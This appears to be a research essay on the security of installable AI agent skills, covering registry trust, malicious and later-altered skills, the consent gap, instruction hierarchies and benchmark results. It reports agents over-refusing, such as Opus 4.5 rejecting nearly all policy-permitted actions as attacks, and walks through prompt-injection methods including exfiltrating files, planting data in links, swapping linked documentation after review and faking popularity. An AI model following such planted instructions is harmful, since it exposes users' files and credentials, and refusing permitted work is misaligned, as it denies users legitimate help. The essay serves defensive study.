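Reviewing skills one at a time can miss what two of them make possible together. Suppose one skill reads expense files and never uses the network, while another posts updates to an online service and never opens local files. An agent with both can read the expenses and post them. This could happen by accident, if the user asks for an update on the month and the agent includes salaries from the expense files, or because the agent follows instructions on a web page.

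*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used data from spring 2026 to measure how often such pairs occur on ClawHub. The team tried to download 5,128 listings and obtained 1,520. A program then searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over the network, starting other programs and using passwords or keys. The team drew up ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. One is reading files and sending data, which counts as possible data theft.

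On this test 869 skills, or 57.2%, matched a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 passed, and the team checked every pair of them:

```text
number of pairs = 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575
```

Of these pairs, 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one combination that neither skill matched alone. This figure is an upper bound because the program looked for patterns in words as well as code. A link in the documentation could count as network access, and a note that a skill needs no API keys could count as access to passwords.

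The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 hits because a pair can match several combinations. To estimate how many were real, the team drew 20 hits for each combination, 200 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each judged every hit in the sample, and a person then reviewed both judgments and made the decision.

| Forbidden combination | Share of all hits | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and send data | 42.7% | 2 of 20 |
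| Read system settings and send data | 22.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Use passwords or keys and send data | 17.2% | 5 of 20 |
| Use passwords or keys, read files and send data | 8.9% | 5 of 20 |
| Collect system information and send data | 3.8% | 3 of 20 |
| Read system settings and start programs | 1.5% | 9 of 20 |
| The other four combinations | 3.4% | 10 of 80 |

These judgments, weighted by their share of the hits, give an estimate that 18.2% of hits are real, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. Multiplying this by the raw rate (0.182 × 22.25%) gives an estimate that 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600, are risky. The calculation assumes that each pair's hits are either all real or all false. Without that assumption, the 18.2% estimate implies only that at most 6.78% of pairs are risky.

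The result depends heavily on a few decisions. Because the first combination accounts for 42.7% of the hits, changing one of its 20 verdicts would move the overall rate by about two points. The only human judge saw the models' answers first and upheld all 159 on which they agreed. The capability labels are also unreliable. When Sonnet relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the search program was only slightly better than chance. The team also didn't check sets of three or more skills.

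If the 4.05% figure is about right, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, about two of them risky, and forty skills would form 780 pairs, about 32 of them risky. People do not pick skills at random, though. And since more than half of all the skills matched a forbidden combination on their own, someone with ten ordinary skills has very probably installed at least one that does.

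Wang and colleagues also tested whether a risky pair of skills makes a model more willing to do harm. They asked six models from Chinese developers to download a file and run it, and varied only the skills in the system prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, in 11 with a pair that matched the forbidden combination for this action, and in 12 with an unrelated pair. The risky pair did not raise compliance, and skills of any kind may have lowered it, although the numbers are small.

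The models had no tools in those runs, so the team could record only whether the models agreed in words. The request was also explicit, so the test is a poor match for the expenses example, where nobody asks for anything harmful. In a separate experiment, Claude models did have tools. The harmful request came from planted text in 27 of the 81 runs, and it led to a forbidden tool call in none of those 27. The study is fair evidence that skills with complementary capabilities are common, but not that installing two of them together often leads to harm.

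The paper proposes a check that runs when a skill is installed. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already present and warns or blocks if this completes a new forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond, but with the current search program, about four in five of the hits behind its warnings would be false. It also stops flagging a combination once the installed skills contain it, which would happen early for most users.

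### Where the authority comes from

Wang and colleagues' SkillReact analysis assigns capabilities to skills. Strictly speaking, a skill has none, since an agent with a shell could already read files and use the network before its user installed any skill. On this view, the deployer chose a dangerous toolset T, and the skill only reveals the danger. The remedy would be to narrow T and worry less about who wrote the skill's instructions.

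This view has good support. Xiong and Zhang separate what a skill declares, what the host permits and what runs, and note that identical text can carry different capabilities in different deployments. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) showed the same thing in practice in an early experiment, reported in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They altered one of Anthropic's skills for editing presentations so that it also sent each finished file to an outside server.

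In Claude Code, the upload succeeded after the testers had told the harness not to ask again about similar commands. In Claude's web interface, the same skill failed because the harness allowed outgoing traffic only to services that supply software packages. Both cases had the same I, and the difference in T changed the outcome. The protection was only partial, though. The team changed the skill to put private data into a link in the agent's answer, which would leak the data if the user opened it. A deployer listing everything T allows therefore has to include the text of the answer.

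The objection is correct about what an agent can do, but it does not settle which of those actions the agent takes. This hardly matters for the invoice agent with three functions, because the worst it can do is write a bad draft. An agent with a shell can do anything from adding up a column of figures to deleting the accounts, and the skill's author strongly influences which of these it does. The user granted those broad powers for their own purposes. The gap between what people think they approved and what a skill can then do is called the consent gap.

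To see what risk downloaded instructions add, one has to compare two agents with the same tools, only one of which has a skill. A coding agent with a shell and no skills is already risky, because the model can make mistakes and can read a hostile file. Comparing a coding agent that has a skill with a three-function invoice agent therefore mixes the effect of a broad toolset (T) with the effect of the downloaded instructions (I).

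### Installed skills and untrusted web pages

Agents with fixed toolsets can also read hostile text. The invoice agent reads documents from strangers, and the email assistant in OWASP's example goes wrong without any downloaded skill. It might therefore seem that a skill is just another source of untrusted text and that the usual defences should apply.

Those defences depend on the rule that an agent should not follow instructions it finds in outside data. Some mark outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Others train the model to ignore instructions in tool results, or search the data for instructions and remove them. An invoice agent loses nothing by ignoring every instruction in an invoice. But a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow, so an agent that applied the rule to skills could not use them. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues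 (2026) conclude in *SKILL-INJECT* that such defences do not carry over to skills, because the agent would have to tell bad instructions from good ones.

An agent often cannot tell from an instruction's wording alone whether it is legitimate. An instruction to copy each finished report to a central archive is ordinary if the company owns the archive and theft if somebody else does. The agent needs to know who owns the archive and what the company permits, and the skill's text is not a trustworthy source for either.

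In stricter defences, software fixes the order of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. The invoice agent, for example, could be set to read the invoice, look up the vendor and write the draft, and no text in the invoice could add a fourth step. Schmotz and colleagues argue that this approach also fails with skills, because the steps are in the skill, which the agent reads only while it works.

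That argument is a little too strong. A harness could read the skill first, make a fixed plan from the skill and the user's request, and then treat the invoices as data. This would protect the user from whoever wrote the invoices, but not from the skill's author, whose instructions would be part of the plan. The approach would suit only skills whose steps do not depend on what the agent finds as it works.

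In one respect, a skill is easier to guard against than a web page or an email. A user can't review an email that hasn't arrived yet, but a skill is on the disk before the agent uses it, so a careful user can read it first and compare it with the previous version. This advantage holds only if the folder contains all the instructions the agent will follow. If the skill tells the agent to fetch more instructions from a website, the reviewer sees the address, but the site's owner can change those instructions after the review.

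## What users, registries and agents take on trust

Someone who installs a skill without checking every file trusts that other people were honest and careful. Li, Wu and colleagues list three assumptions in the Agent Skills framework: that a skill's description matches what it does, that the files on disk are the ones the user approved, and that one approval covers every later use. Users also rely on signs of popularity and on the limits set by the harness.

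| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The author is honest and competent | Users, registries, and agents that pick a skill by its description | The user, and anyone whose data the agent can reach |
| Downloads, stars or the host repository show quality | Users, and agents that search for new skills | The user, and honest authors whose skills rank lower |
| The text that someone reviewed is the text that will run | Registries and companies that check a skill once | Mainly existing users, who have no reason to check again |
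| Approval at installation covers what happens afterwards | The harness | The user, and colleagues who share the skill |
| The harness gives a skill no more authority than the task needs | The user | The owner of the files and accounts within the agent's reach, often an employer |

A registry that hosts a harmful skill can lose some of its reputation, and its staff have to clean up, but any files and passwords the skill steals usually belong to someone else.

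### The author is honest and competent

A user can learn little about a skill's author from a registry. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, and in early 2026 ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old. Claude's platform rejects skill names that contain "anthropic" or "claude", which makes it a little harder to pass a skill off as official. But the author can still write almost anything in the description, which both users and agents use to choose skills.

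In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources, meaning skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic. Taken literally, this advice rules out nearly everything on ClawHub and skills.sh. Anthropic evidently expects people to install other skills too, because it explains on the same page how to audit one. It recommends checking every file, including scripts and images, for network calls or file access that do not fit the skill's purpose.

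Most skill authors appear to be honest. The security company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It classed over 3,000 (about one in 300) as malicious and more than 25,000 as suspicious, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The malicious share depends heavily on which skills ESET had scanned. In March, when it had scanned only 60,000, about one in 100 was malicious.

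At a rate of one malicious skill in 300, a user who picked forty skills at random would have about a one in eight chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − (299/300)^40). People don't pick at random, and someone who installs only skills by well-known authors probably faces a lower risk. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any malicious skills that ESET missed.

Liu and colleagues list negligent developers as a separate source of risk, alongside malicious authors and outsiders who take over an honest author's account. Their detection software could not reliably distinguish carelessness from malice, because both can produce the same dangerous code.

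Carelessness can also expose users to attack. Li, Wu and colleagues describe skills, apparently written with a model's help, that call for software packages that do not exist. If an attacker later publishes a package under that name, the skill will install it. More often, a poorly written skill probably just wastes time or produces a wrong result. Public skills scored only moderately for quality in SkillsBench, so users have reason to doubt the competence of even honest authors.

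### Downloads, stars and host repositories show quality

Anthropic's advice is to judge a skill by where it comes from, and it does not mention popularity. Registries give popularity more weight. Vercel, for example, presents skills.sh as a leaderboard. A user choosing among ten similar skills has few quick ways to compare them other than popularity.

Xiong and Zhang measured what such a user could find on ClawHub, using a copy of the registry from 22 June 2026.

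| What the registry or the skill contains | Share |
|---|---|
| The name of an owner | 99.82% of 65,175 listings |
| A status from at least one automated review | 99.51% of listings |
| More than one version | 41.32% of listings |
| At least one comment | 1.72% of listings |
| Neither a star nor a comment | 77.86% of listings |
| Text pointing to at least one kind of privileged action | 85.06% of 64,324 readable skills |
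| Text pointing to four or more kinds | 25.25% of readable skills |

ClawHub can show which account published almost any skill, but it rarely shows what another user thought of the skill. Users may not be able to read the comments that do exist. Xiong and Zhang could collect comment text in March, but by June the listing pages showed only the number of comments.

The 85.06% figure comes from a search for crude text patterns, so some matches will be mistakes. Even a correct match does not mean the skill is harmful. A backup skill has to read and write files, and a skill for publishing a website has to run commands and use the network. Whether either is harmful depends on which files it touches, where it sends them and what the user wanted. Xiong and Zhang asked two security specialists to judge a sample of skills under rules that did not treat a sensitive capability alone as a reason to flag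 one.

Skills with no comments or stars had text matching an average of 2.32 of the twelve kinds of privileged action, fewer than the 2.92 for skills with at least one comment. The problem is how many unreviewed skills there are. About 42,160 listings have text pointing to a privileged action but no star or comment to suggest that another user has looked at them.

Downloads are more common than comments, with a median of 515 per listing, but they are hard to interpret. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads predicted which skills would still be listed three weeks later. Across the whole registry, skills with more downloads were somewhat more likely to remain. Among the 31,031 skills created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. This is a weak test, because only 465 of these skills disappeared and a listing can vanish for reasons unrelated to quality. The results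 do not show that more downloads mean a better skill.

Popularity is also easy to fake or borrow. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the security firm Mitiga Labs published a test skill on skills.sh in February 2026 and inflated the skill's download count and reputation score. In an experiment discussed below, another security firm, AIR, got its skill accepted into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, The Hacker News (2026) reports. GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, so the new skill appeared with stars earned by other people's work.

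Agents that search for skills on a user's behalf can also recommend malicious ones. *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which researchers at the security company Island asked several assistants to find free add-ons. Gemini and ChatGPT both named the same malicious repository as their first choice for an MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Claude Code, asked for a skill, recommended a genuine one but also passed on the installation steps for a malicious one. In other runs it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. The report does not give the number of runs, so these cases show that the error happens but not how often.

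One of the fakes that Island found copied the name and layout of a project with over 67,000 stars but had only 63. A user who compared the star counts would probably notice, but one who saw only the copy could take it for a small, genuine project. Island also found more than 600 listings for malicious repositories in public AI registries. Some registries automatically copy a repository's introductory page, including any harmful link, so a listing there does not show that anyone at the registry checked the project.

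### The reviewed text is the text that will run

A review covers only the version of a skill that existed at the time, and the author can publish a new one the next day. Updates are routine on ClawHub, where 41.32% of listings have several versions. Most updates presumably fix or improve something, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers published harmless copies of existing skills and added harmful instructions once the download counts had grown.

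The code that a skill runs can also change while every file in the skill stays the same. If a script uses a software package without stating which version it needs, the computer fetches the current version each time the script runs. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer cannot find harmful code at installation if it is written later. The security firm SafeDep demonstrated the danger in January 2026.

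A linked page creates the same problem with instructions. In June 2026 AIR reported on a skill it had published that referred agents to a documentation page the firm controlled. After the skill passed review and people installed it, AIR changed the page, and agents that followed the new text sent the firm their users' email addresses.

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed this. The Hacker News notes that the firm was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same report. Li, Wu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the 26,000 figure as fact.

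The method is better documented than how widely it spread. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file and the public record of its acceptance on GitHub, and found no harmful line in the skill. Its steps were what a competent author might write for a new and changing tool, and only the web address was wrong. A reader would have needed to know the address of the real documentation to notice. On 23 September, three months after AIR published its report, the file was still in the public repository.

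AIR also scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, refer to outside instructions that could change. This is again the firm's own count, which Li, Wu and colleagues cite. Many of those links may lead to reputable sites and never cause trouble. Anthropic's documentation warns that material from an outside address may contain malicious instructions, and that changes to it can compromise even a trustworthy skill.

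One proposed remedy ties the user's approval to a digital fingerprint of the skill's files, so any edit triggers a new request for approval. This would catch a changed SKILL.md or script, but Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it would have missed AIR's change, because the firm edited a web page rather than the skill's files. It would miss a new version of an outside package for the same reason.

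Outsiders have also lost one way to compare versions of ClawHub's skills. A public GitHub repository that held copies of the published files became inaccessible between March and June 2026, so Xiong and Zhang had to rely on a copy they had saved in March.

When someone discovers a harmful change, the registry can quickly remove the listing but not the copies on users' computers. In the skills.sh campaign, Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills that researchers had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand. A user who never hears about the removal will keep the skill.

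### Approval at installation covers what happens afterwards

Liu and colleagues define the consent gap as the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. In their account, users accept a whole skill without reviewing its capabilities. While the agent works, they then see so many permission prompts that they stop paying attention.

In terms of the previous section's sets, the gap is everything in A (the available actions) that is not in D (the declared ones):

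```text
consent gap = A \ D
```

For the meeting-notes skill, D consists of reading the user's notes, reading a template and saving a summary. On a laptop where the agent has a shell, A also includes deleting the notes, sending them to someone and opening unrelated files. A user who approves the skill has only those first three actions in mind.

Li, Wu and colleagues add that the approval lasts for all later sessions and covers harmless and irreversible actions alike. It also still applies when the skill's text changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version. An attacker who takes over an author's account therefore inherits the approval of everyone who has installed the skill.

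Both papers illustrate the gap with a demonstration from December 2025. Researchers at Cato CTRL, a security research group, altered a skill for making GIF images so that it also downloaded and ran ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The agent received only the script's ordinary output, with no sign of the download or the ransomware. The demonstration shows that a skill with an ordinary, plausible purpose can hide a serious attack, but not how often this happens.

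The two papers' claim that a skill needs no further confirmation after installation is overstated. Many harnesses still show a prompt before running a command, and installing a skill does not by itself turn those prompts off. In Schmotz and colleagues' experiment, the testers had turned them off separately. How much a skill can do without further confirmation therefore depends on the harness and on how the user has answered earlier prompts.

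Even a careful user may not learn much from a permission prompt. It might show that the agent wants to run a script called `convert.py`, which one would expect from a GIF skill, without showing what the script does. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can use tools in ways that do not match its stated purpose, but leaves users to work out when this is happening.

One person's approval of a skill can also apply to others. When someone uploads a skill to the Claude API, every member of that workspace can use it, including colleagues who have not seen it, but on claude.ai each person has to upload a skill separately. If a skill adds instructions to an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, the agent will keep reading them after the user has deleted the skill.

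### The harness gives the skill no more authority than it needs

A user might expect a skill for writing minutes to have less access to the computer than a skill for managing servers. In practice the access depends mainly on the product. Anthropic's documentation sets out what network access a skill has in each of three places:

| Where the skill runs | Network access |
|---|---|
| Claude API | None, and the skill cannot install further software |
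| claude.ai | Full, partial or none, depending on the user's and administrator's settings |
| Claude Code | Full, the same as any other program on the computer |

Each platform sets these limits regardless of what the skill is for. The meeting-notes skill has network access in Claude Code even though it doesn't need it, and a skill that looks up flight prices cannot work on the API because the API blocks the access it needs. The API's rule protects users well against data theft over the network, but it blocks useful connections as well as harmful ones.

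Harnesses also differ in whether they apply the "allowed-tools" field. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that this inconsistency can be worse than having no declaration. A reviewer may test and approve a skill in a harness that applies the field, then pass it to a colleague whose harness ignores it. The colleague then has false grounds for trusting the skill.

Claude Code offers modes that restrict an agent's access to files and the network. Users have to turn them on, and those who have never thought about the problem are unlikely to. Anthropic advises particular care with systems that hold sensitive data or carry out critical operations.

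If a skill used at work has more access than it needs and abuses it, the employer and its customers may lose more than the person who installed it. Victims may also need to do more than change their passwords. Island investigated one kind of theft in which the malware also took active login sessions, and it advised victims to end those sessions and revoke access keys as well.

### The case for open registries

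Supporters of open registries can point out that package registries such as npm also run on trust. Security problems are common there too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which one compromised npm maintainer could affect thousands of packages, and another study that found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,000 extensions for the code editor VS Code. Developers still use these systems because writing everything themselves would take far more work.

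By that standard, one malicious skill in 300 does not look exceptional, although the rates are not directly comparable because the studies define and detect problems differently. Strict entry rules would also shut out many authors who are not programmers.

The comparison with packages is weaker for updates. A programmer can record the exact version of every npm package in a project, so that the next installation uses the same ones. The Agent Skills specification does not require a version number or tie approval to a skill's content. A company can make up for much of this by keeping its own reviewed copies of skills, with no links to outside instructions. That takes time, which a person installing skills at home may not have.

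Another advantage of plain text is that a person can read a skill, unlike a compiled program. The median SKILL.md on skills.sh has very roughly 1,060 words, which would take under five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Forty skills of average length would take about four hours, not counting scripts or linked pages. Most npm packages also come as readable code, so plain text mainly helps people who are not programmers.

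This advantage matters only if somebody reads the skills, and there is little evidence on whether people do. Liu and colleagues state that users accept skills without reviewing them, but they examined files and did not observe users. Comments on ClawHub are scarce, which fits their claim but does not prove it, because many people read without commenting. AIR advertised its skill to marketers, salespeople and designers on Instagram, and if its figures are right, many installed it because of an advertisement. A proper test would record which files people open before they install a skill, then ask them what the skill can do.

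A few careful readers could, however, review skills for other users and report what they find. Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated enough to make this practical for the most popular skills. The top 1%, about 650 listings, account for 21.36% of all downloads. If their files are as long as the average on skills.sh, one person could read them all in about 64 hours. The top 10% would take ten times as long and still cover only 46.93% of downloads. Reviewers would also have to reread a skill each time a new version came out.

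Even a careful reader would probably have approved AIR's skill, because the only thing Hoppe found wrong in the text was an address that few people would recognise. The argument from readability works well for a short skill with no scripts or links, such as the meeting-notes skill, but much less well for one that fetches its instructions from a website.

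## How models treat harmful instructions inside skill files

If an author, a registry and a user all let a harmful instruction through, the model could still refuse to follow it, because it has to read the instruction before the agent can act on it. Users can rely on this last check only if the model gives the skill's text the right amount of authority and can tell a harmful step from a legitimate one.

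### How developers rank instructions

Developers train models to put instructions from some sources above others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, sets out six levels of authority:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its own messages to the model |
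| Developer | Whoever built the application that uses the model |
| User | The person making the request |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages |

If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level. It should treat text at the bottom level, such as a web page, as information and not follow instructions in it. But a higher-level instruction can give such text authority, and users often do this implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, and the agent should then act on the project's AGENTS.md and README files, even though it receives both as tool output.

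The model has to judge how far this delegation goes. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. It should also consider how much the user knows about the text and controls it, so an AGENTS.md file in the current folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

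OpenAI's passage on tool instructions does not mention installed skills. Users want the agent to follow a skill, just as they do an AGENTS.md file, and installing a skill is a more deliberate act than opening a project that contains instructions. But the user may know very little about what a stranger's skill contains. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover topics such as teenagers and false premises and do not mention skills or tool output.

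Delegation can also be partial. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop passes a customer's preferences to its support assistant and asks it to follow only those about style. The assistant should use the customer's favourite closing phrase but refuse the free shipping also requested there. By the same reasoning, a model should follow the meeting-notes skill on the layout of the minutes, but not on what to do with the user's other files. The model has to infer that limit from the skill's purpose because the user never stated it.

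Parts of a skill's text can reach the model with different levels of authority. The harness usually puts the description in the system prompt, while the full instructions often arrive later as the result of a tool call. Read literally, OpenAI's ranking gives a plain-text description in a developer message the developer's authority, which is higher than the user's. Text written by a stranger could then override a request from the person who installed the skill. OpenAI advises developers to mark untrusted text, which would remove that authority, but the harness has to do the marking.

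Li, Wu and colleagues go further, saying that a skill's instructions have operator-level authority once the agent opens the skill. "Operator" is Anthropic's term for a company that builds a product on its models, roughly OpenAI's "developer". The researchers' description fits text in the system prompt better than text that arrives through a file-reading tool, and the harness determines how a skill's text arrives.

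Anthropic's ranking leaves a similar gap. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, operators and users. Documents and tool outputs are not principals. An installed skill fits none of these categories neatly, because a user chose it, a stranger wrote it, and the harness puts part of it where operators put their instructions. The constitution leaves tool integrations to supplementary guidelines.

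### What the text does not tell the model

Even if skills had a clear rank, a model would still have to judge which of their instructions are harmful. An instruction to upload a backup of each finished presentation can be good practice or theft, depending on who runs the server. Even with the same server, the upload may be acceptable for a sales brochure but forbidden for patient records.

Schmotz and colleagues connect this problem with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of the setting determine whether sharing information is right or wrong. Those norms cover who may send what to whom, and under which conditions.

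Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the problem. Their argument is sound for a model that must decide from the skill's text alone, since training cannot reveal who owns a particular server. It is weaker for a model that can ask the user, as OpenAI recommends for risky instructions, because a single question could resolve the backup case. But someone who knows the answer must be present, and frequent questions would add to the prompts that users already approve without reading.

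### The Skill-Inject experiment

In their first report, in October 2025, Schmotz and colleagues showed with a few demonstrations that they could get harmful skill text past Claude's safeguards. Their Skill-Inject paper, dated February 2026, measures how often agents follow such text. The team added harmful instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning, payments and healthcare, then gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills.

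Thirty of the added instructions were harmful in any context, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Another 41, like the backup, could be harmful or acceptable depending on context. For each of these, the team wrote two policies, one that permitted the action and one that forbade it. Agents attempted the tasks with no policy and with each policy.

Each agent ran in a container, an isolated environment holding only the files for its task. A separate language model then checked the agent's answer, its files and a log of its shell commands to determine whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the added instruction. The team tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current at the start of 2026, each in its developer's own harness.

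The table shows how often eight of them carried out the added instruction. In the last column a higher figure is better, because the policy permits the action.

| Harness and model | Plainly harmful, one run | Plainly harmful, at least one of five runs | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, forbidden | Context-dependent, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 75.3% | 94.4% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
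| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 91.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 80.6% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 97.2% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 83.3% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 72.2% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 86.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 94.4% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

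Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in the first column, still carried out more than a third of the plainly harmful instructions. With about 82 runs per model, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates is unreliable. The paper's abstract gives a top rate of 80%, somewhat above the 75.3% in its results.

For the second column, the team ran 36 plainly harmful instructions five times each in varied settings and counted those that succeeded at least once. The first two columns are not directly comparable because they used different instructions and different judging models. The high rates in the second column still matter for public skills, because a skill with many users gives its author many chances to succeed.

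Seven of the eight models followed plainly harmful instructions more often than context-dependent ones, which is surprising if missing context is the main difficulty. This may be partly because "plainly harmful" describes what an instruction does, which is not always obvious from its wording. Schmotz and colleagues found that models often ran a script without first checking its contents. Attention may also be a factor, since Opus 4.5 rejected nearly all the altered skills when the team asked it to screen them in advance, but carried out 41.5% of the plainly harmful instructions in the middle of a task.

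Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest context-dependent instructions, but this may partly reflect an inability to complete tasks rather than good judgement, since it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks in the runs without a policy. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are better evidence that a model can resist these instructions and remain useful. Both completed 96.1% of the tasks and followed fewer context-dependent instructions than most of the others.

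The team used simple attacks and did not tailor them to particular models, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. However, a user who reads permission prompts carefully might stop some actions that the model would allow. The percentages therefore describe the models, skills and harnesses tested, not how often ordinary users come to harm.

### How much a written policy helps

A policy forbidding the action made models follow fewer of the context-dependent instructions. Across the 11 models with full results, the average share followed fell from 42.5% without a policy to 30.3% with one. GPT-5.2 had the largest relative drop, from 30.2% to 6.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose slightly, from 37.4% to 41.0%, which may be chance.

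Schmotz and colleagues treat every action taken under a forbidding policy as a clear security failure, which is a little too strict for the backup case. Their sample policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations but does not list the approved ones, so the model must still decide whether the server in the skill is approved. A model that guesses wrong has not necessarily ignored the policy. It would have to guess less if the company named its approved servers.

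The two policies together give a better test of judgement than either does alone. A model that applied them perfectly would carry out none of the forbidden instructions and all of the permitted ones:

```text
policy gap = rate when permitted - rate when forbidden
perfect model:        100% - 0%    = 100 points
GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini:   74.8% - 45.3% = 29.5 points
GPT-5.2:              21.6% - 6.5%  = 15.1 points
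Opus 4.5:              1.4% - 7.2%  = -5.8 points
```

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini has the largest gap of the 11 models, but it is one of the easiest to mislead. The safer models mostly refuse in both cases. Opus 4.5 carried out only two of 139 permitted instructions, and in its logged explanations it described the permission as part of an attack.

That suspicion is understandable, because Schmotz and colleagues introduced each policy as a security protocol from the system administrator, and a real attacker might do the same. They tried several other ways of presenting the policy, but none reliably changed the result. The comparison between developers is also imperfect, because the team put the policy in the system prompt for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but in AGENTS.md for Codex. Still, in this test Opus 4.5 would have been safe but unhelpful for a company with a legitimate backup skill.

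### How descriptions affect which skill the model chooses

A model has to open a skill before it can judge the instructions inside, and it decides whether to open it largely from the description. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes two steps in selecting a skill from a large catalogue. Search software first ranks the skills, often by how close their wording is in meaning to the request, and the model then picks one from the shortlist.

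Neither step normally involves watching a skill run. Two skills with the same description look alike to the model even if one behaves quite differently from its description. Badhe and Tiwari tested attacks on a collection of 327 real skills and found vulnerabilities at several stages besides execution. They argue that a misleading description can strongly influence the model's choice because the model has little other information.

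Anthropic's success in rewording the descriptions of its own skills supports the same conclusion. A dishonest author can also reword a description, and a user who sees only the finished result may never learn which skills the agent passed over. The ranking step matters most when an agent searches a registry on the user's behalf. It matters less for someone with forty installed skills, since the harness usually shows the model all their descriptions.

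A description can also influence what the agent does after it opens a skill. In another Skill-Inject test, the attacker controlled a sentence in the description as well as the added instruction. On average across GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, agents followed the instruction 52.8% of the time, up from 38.7%. Under a forbidding policy, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, which cancelled much of the policy's benefit.

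Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description has this effect because the model reads it at the start, in the system prompt. The extra sentence may also work simply by giving the model a second piece of text that supports the action, and the test cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, anyone reviewing a skill should read its description as carefully as its instructions.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

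Developers have strong reasons to train models that resist injection, and some recent figures are much better than those from Skill-Inject. Anthropic's results from July 2026, which appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
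| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Attackers given a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. This supports the claim that Anthropic's models have steadily improved. There is less support for the same claim about OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor. The results also come from one developer testing its own and its competitors' products.

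The benchmark covers indirect injection, in which hostile text reaches the model through material it handles during a task, such as a web page or a tool result. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring every instruction in such material. It cannot do that with a skill, because the user wants it to follow the skill's legitimate instructions. A good score therefore does not show that the model can separate those instructions from harmful ones.

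Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had very different results on the two kinds of test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. In Skill-Inject, much simpler attacks on the same model succeeded in 41.5% of single runs when the instruction was plainly harmful. The tasks and harnesses differed, so the skill format may not explain the whole difference, but the Gray Swan score would have been a poor predictor of how the model behaved with skills.

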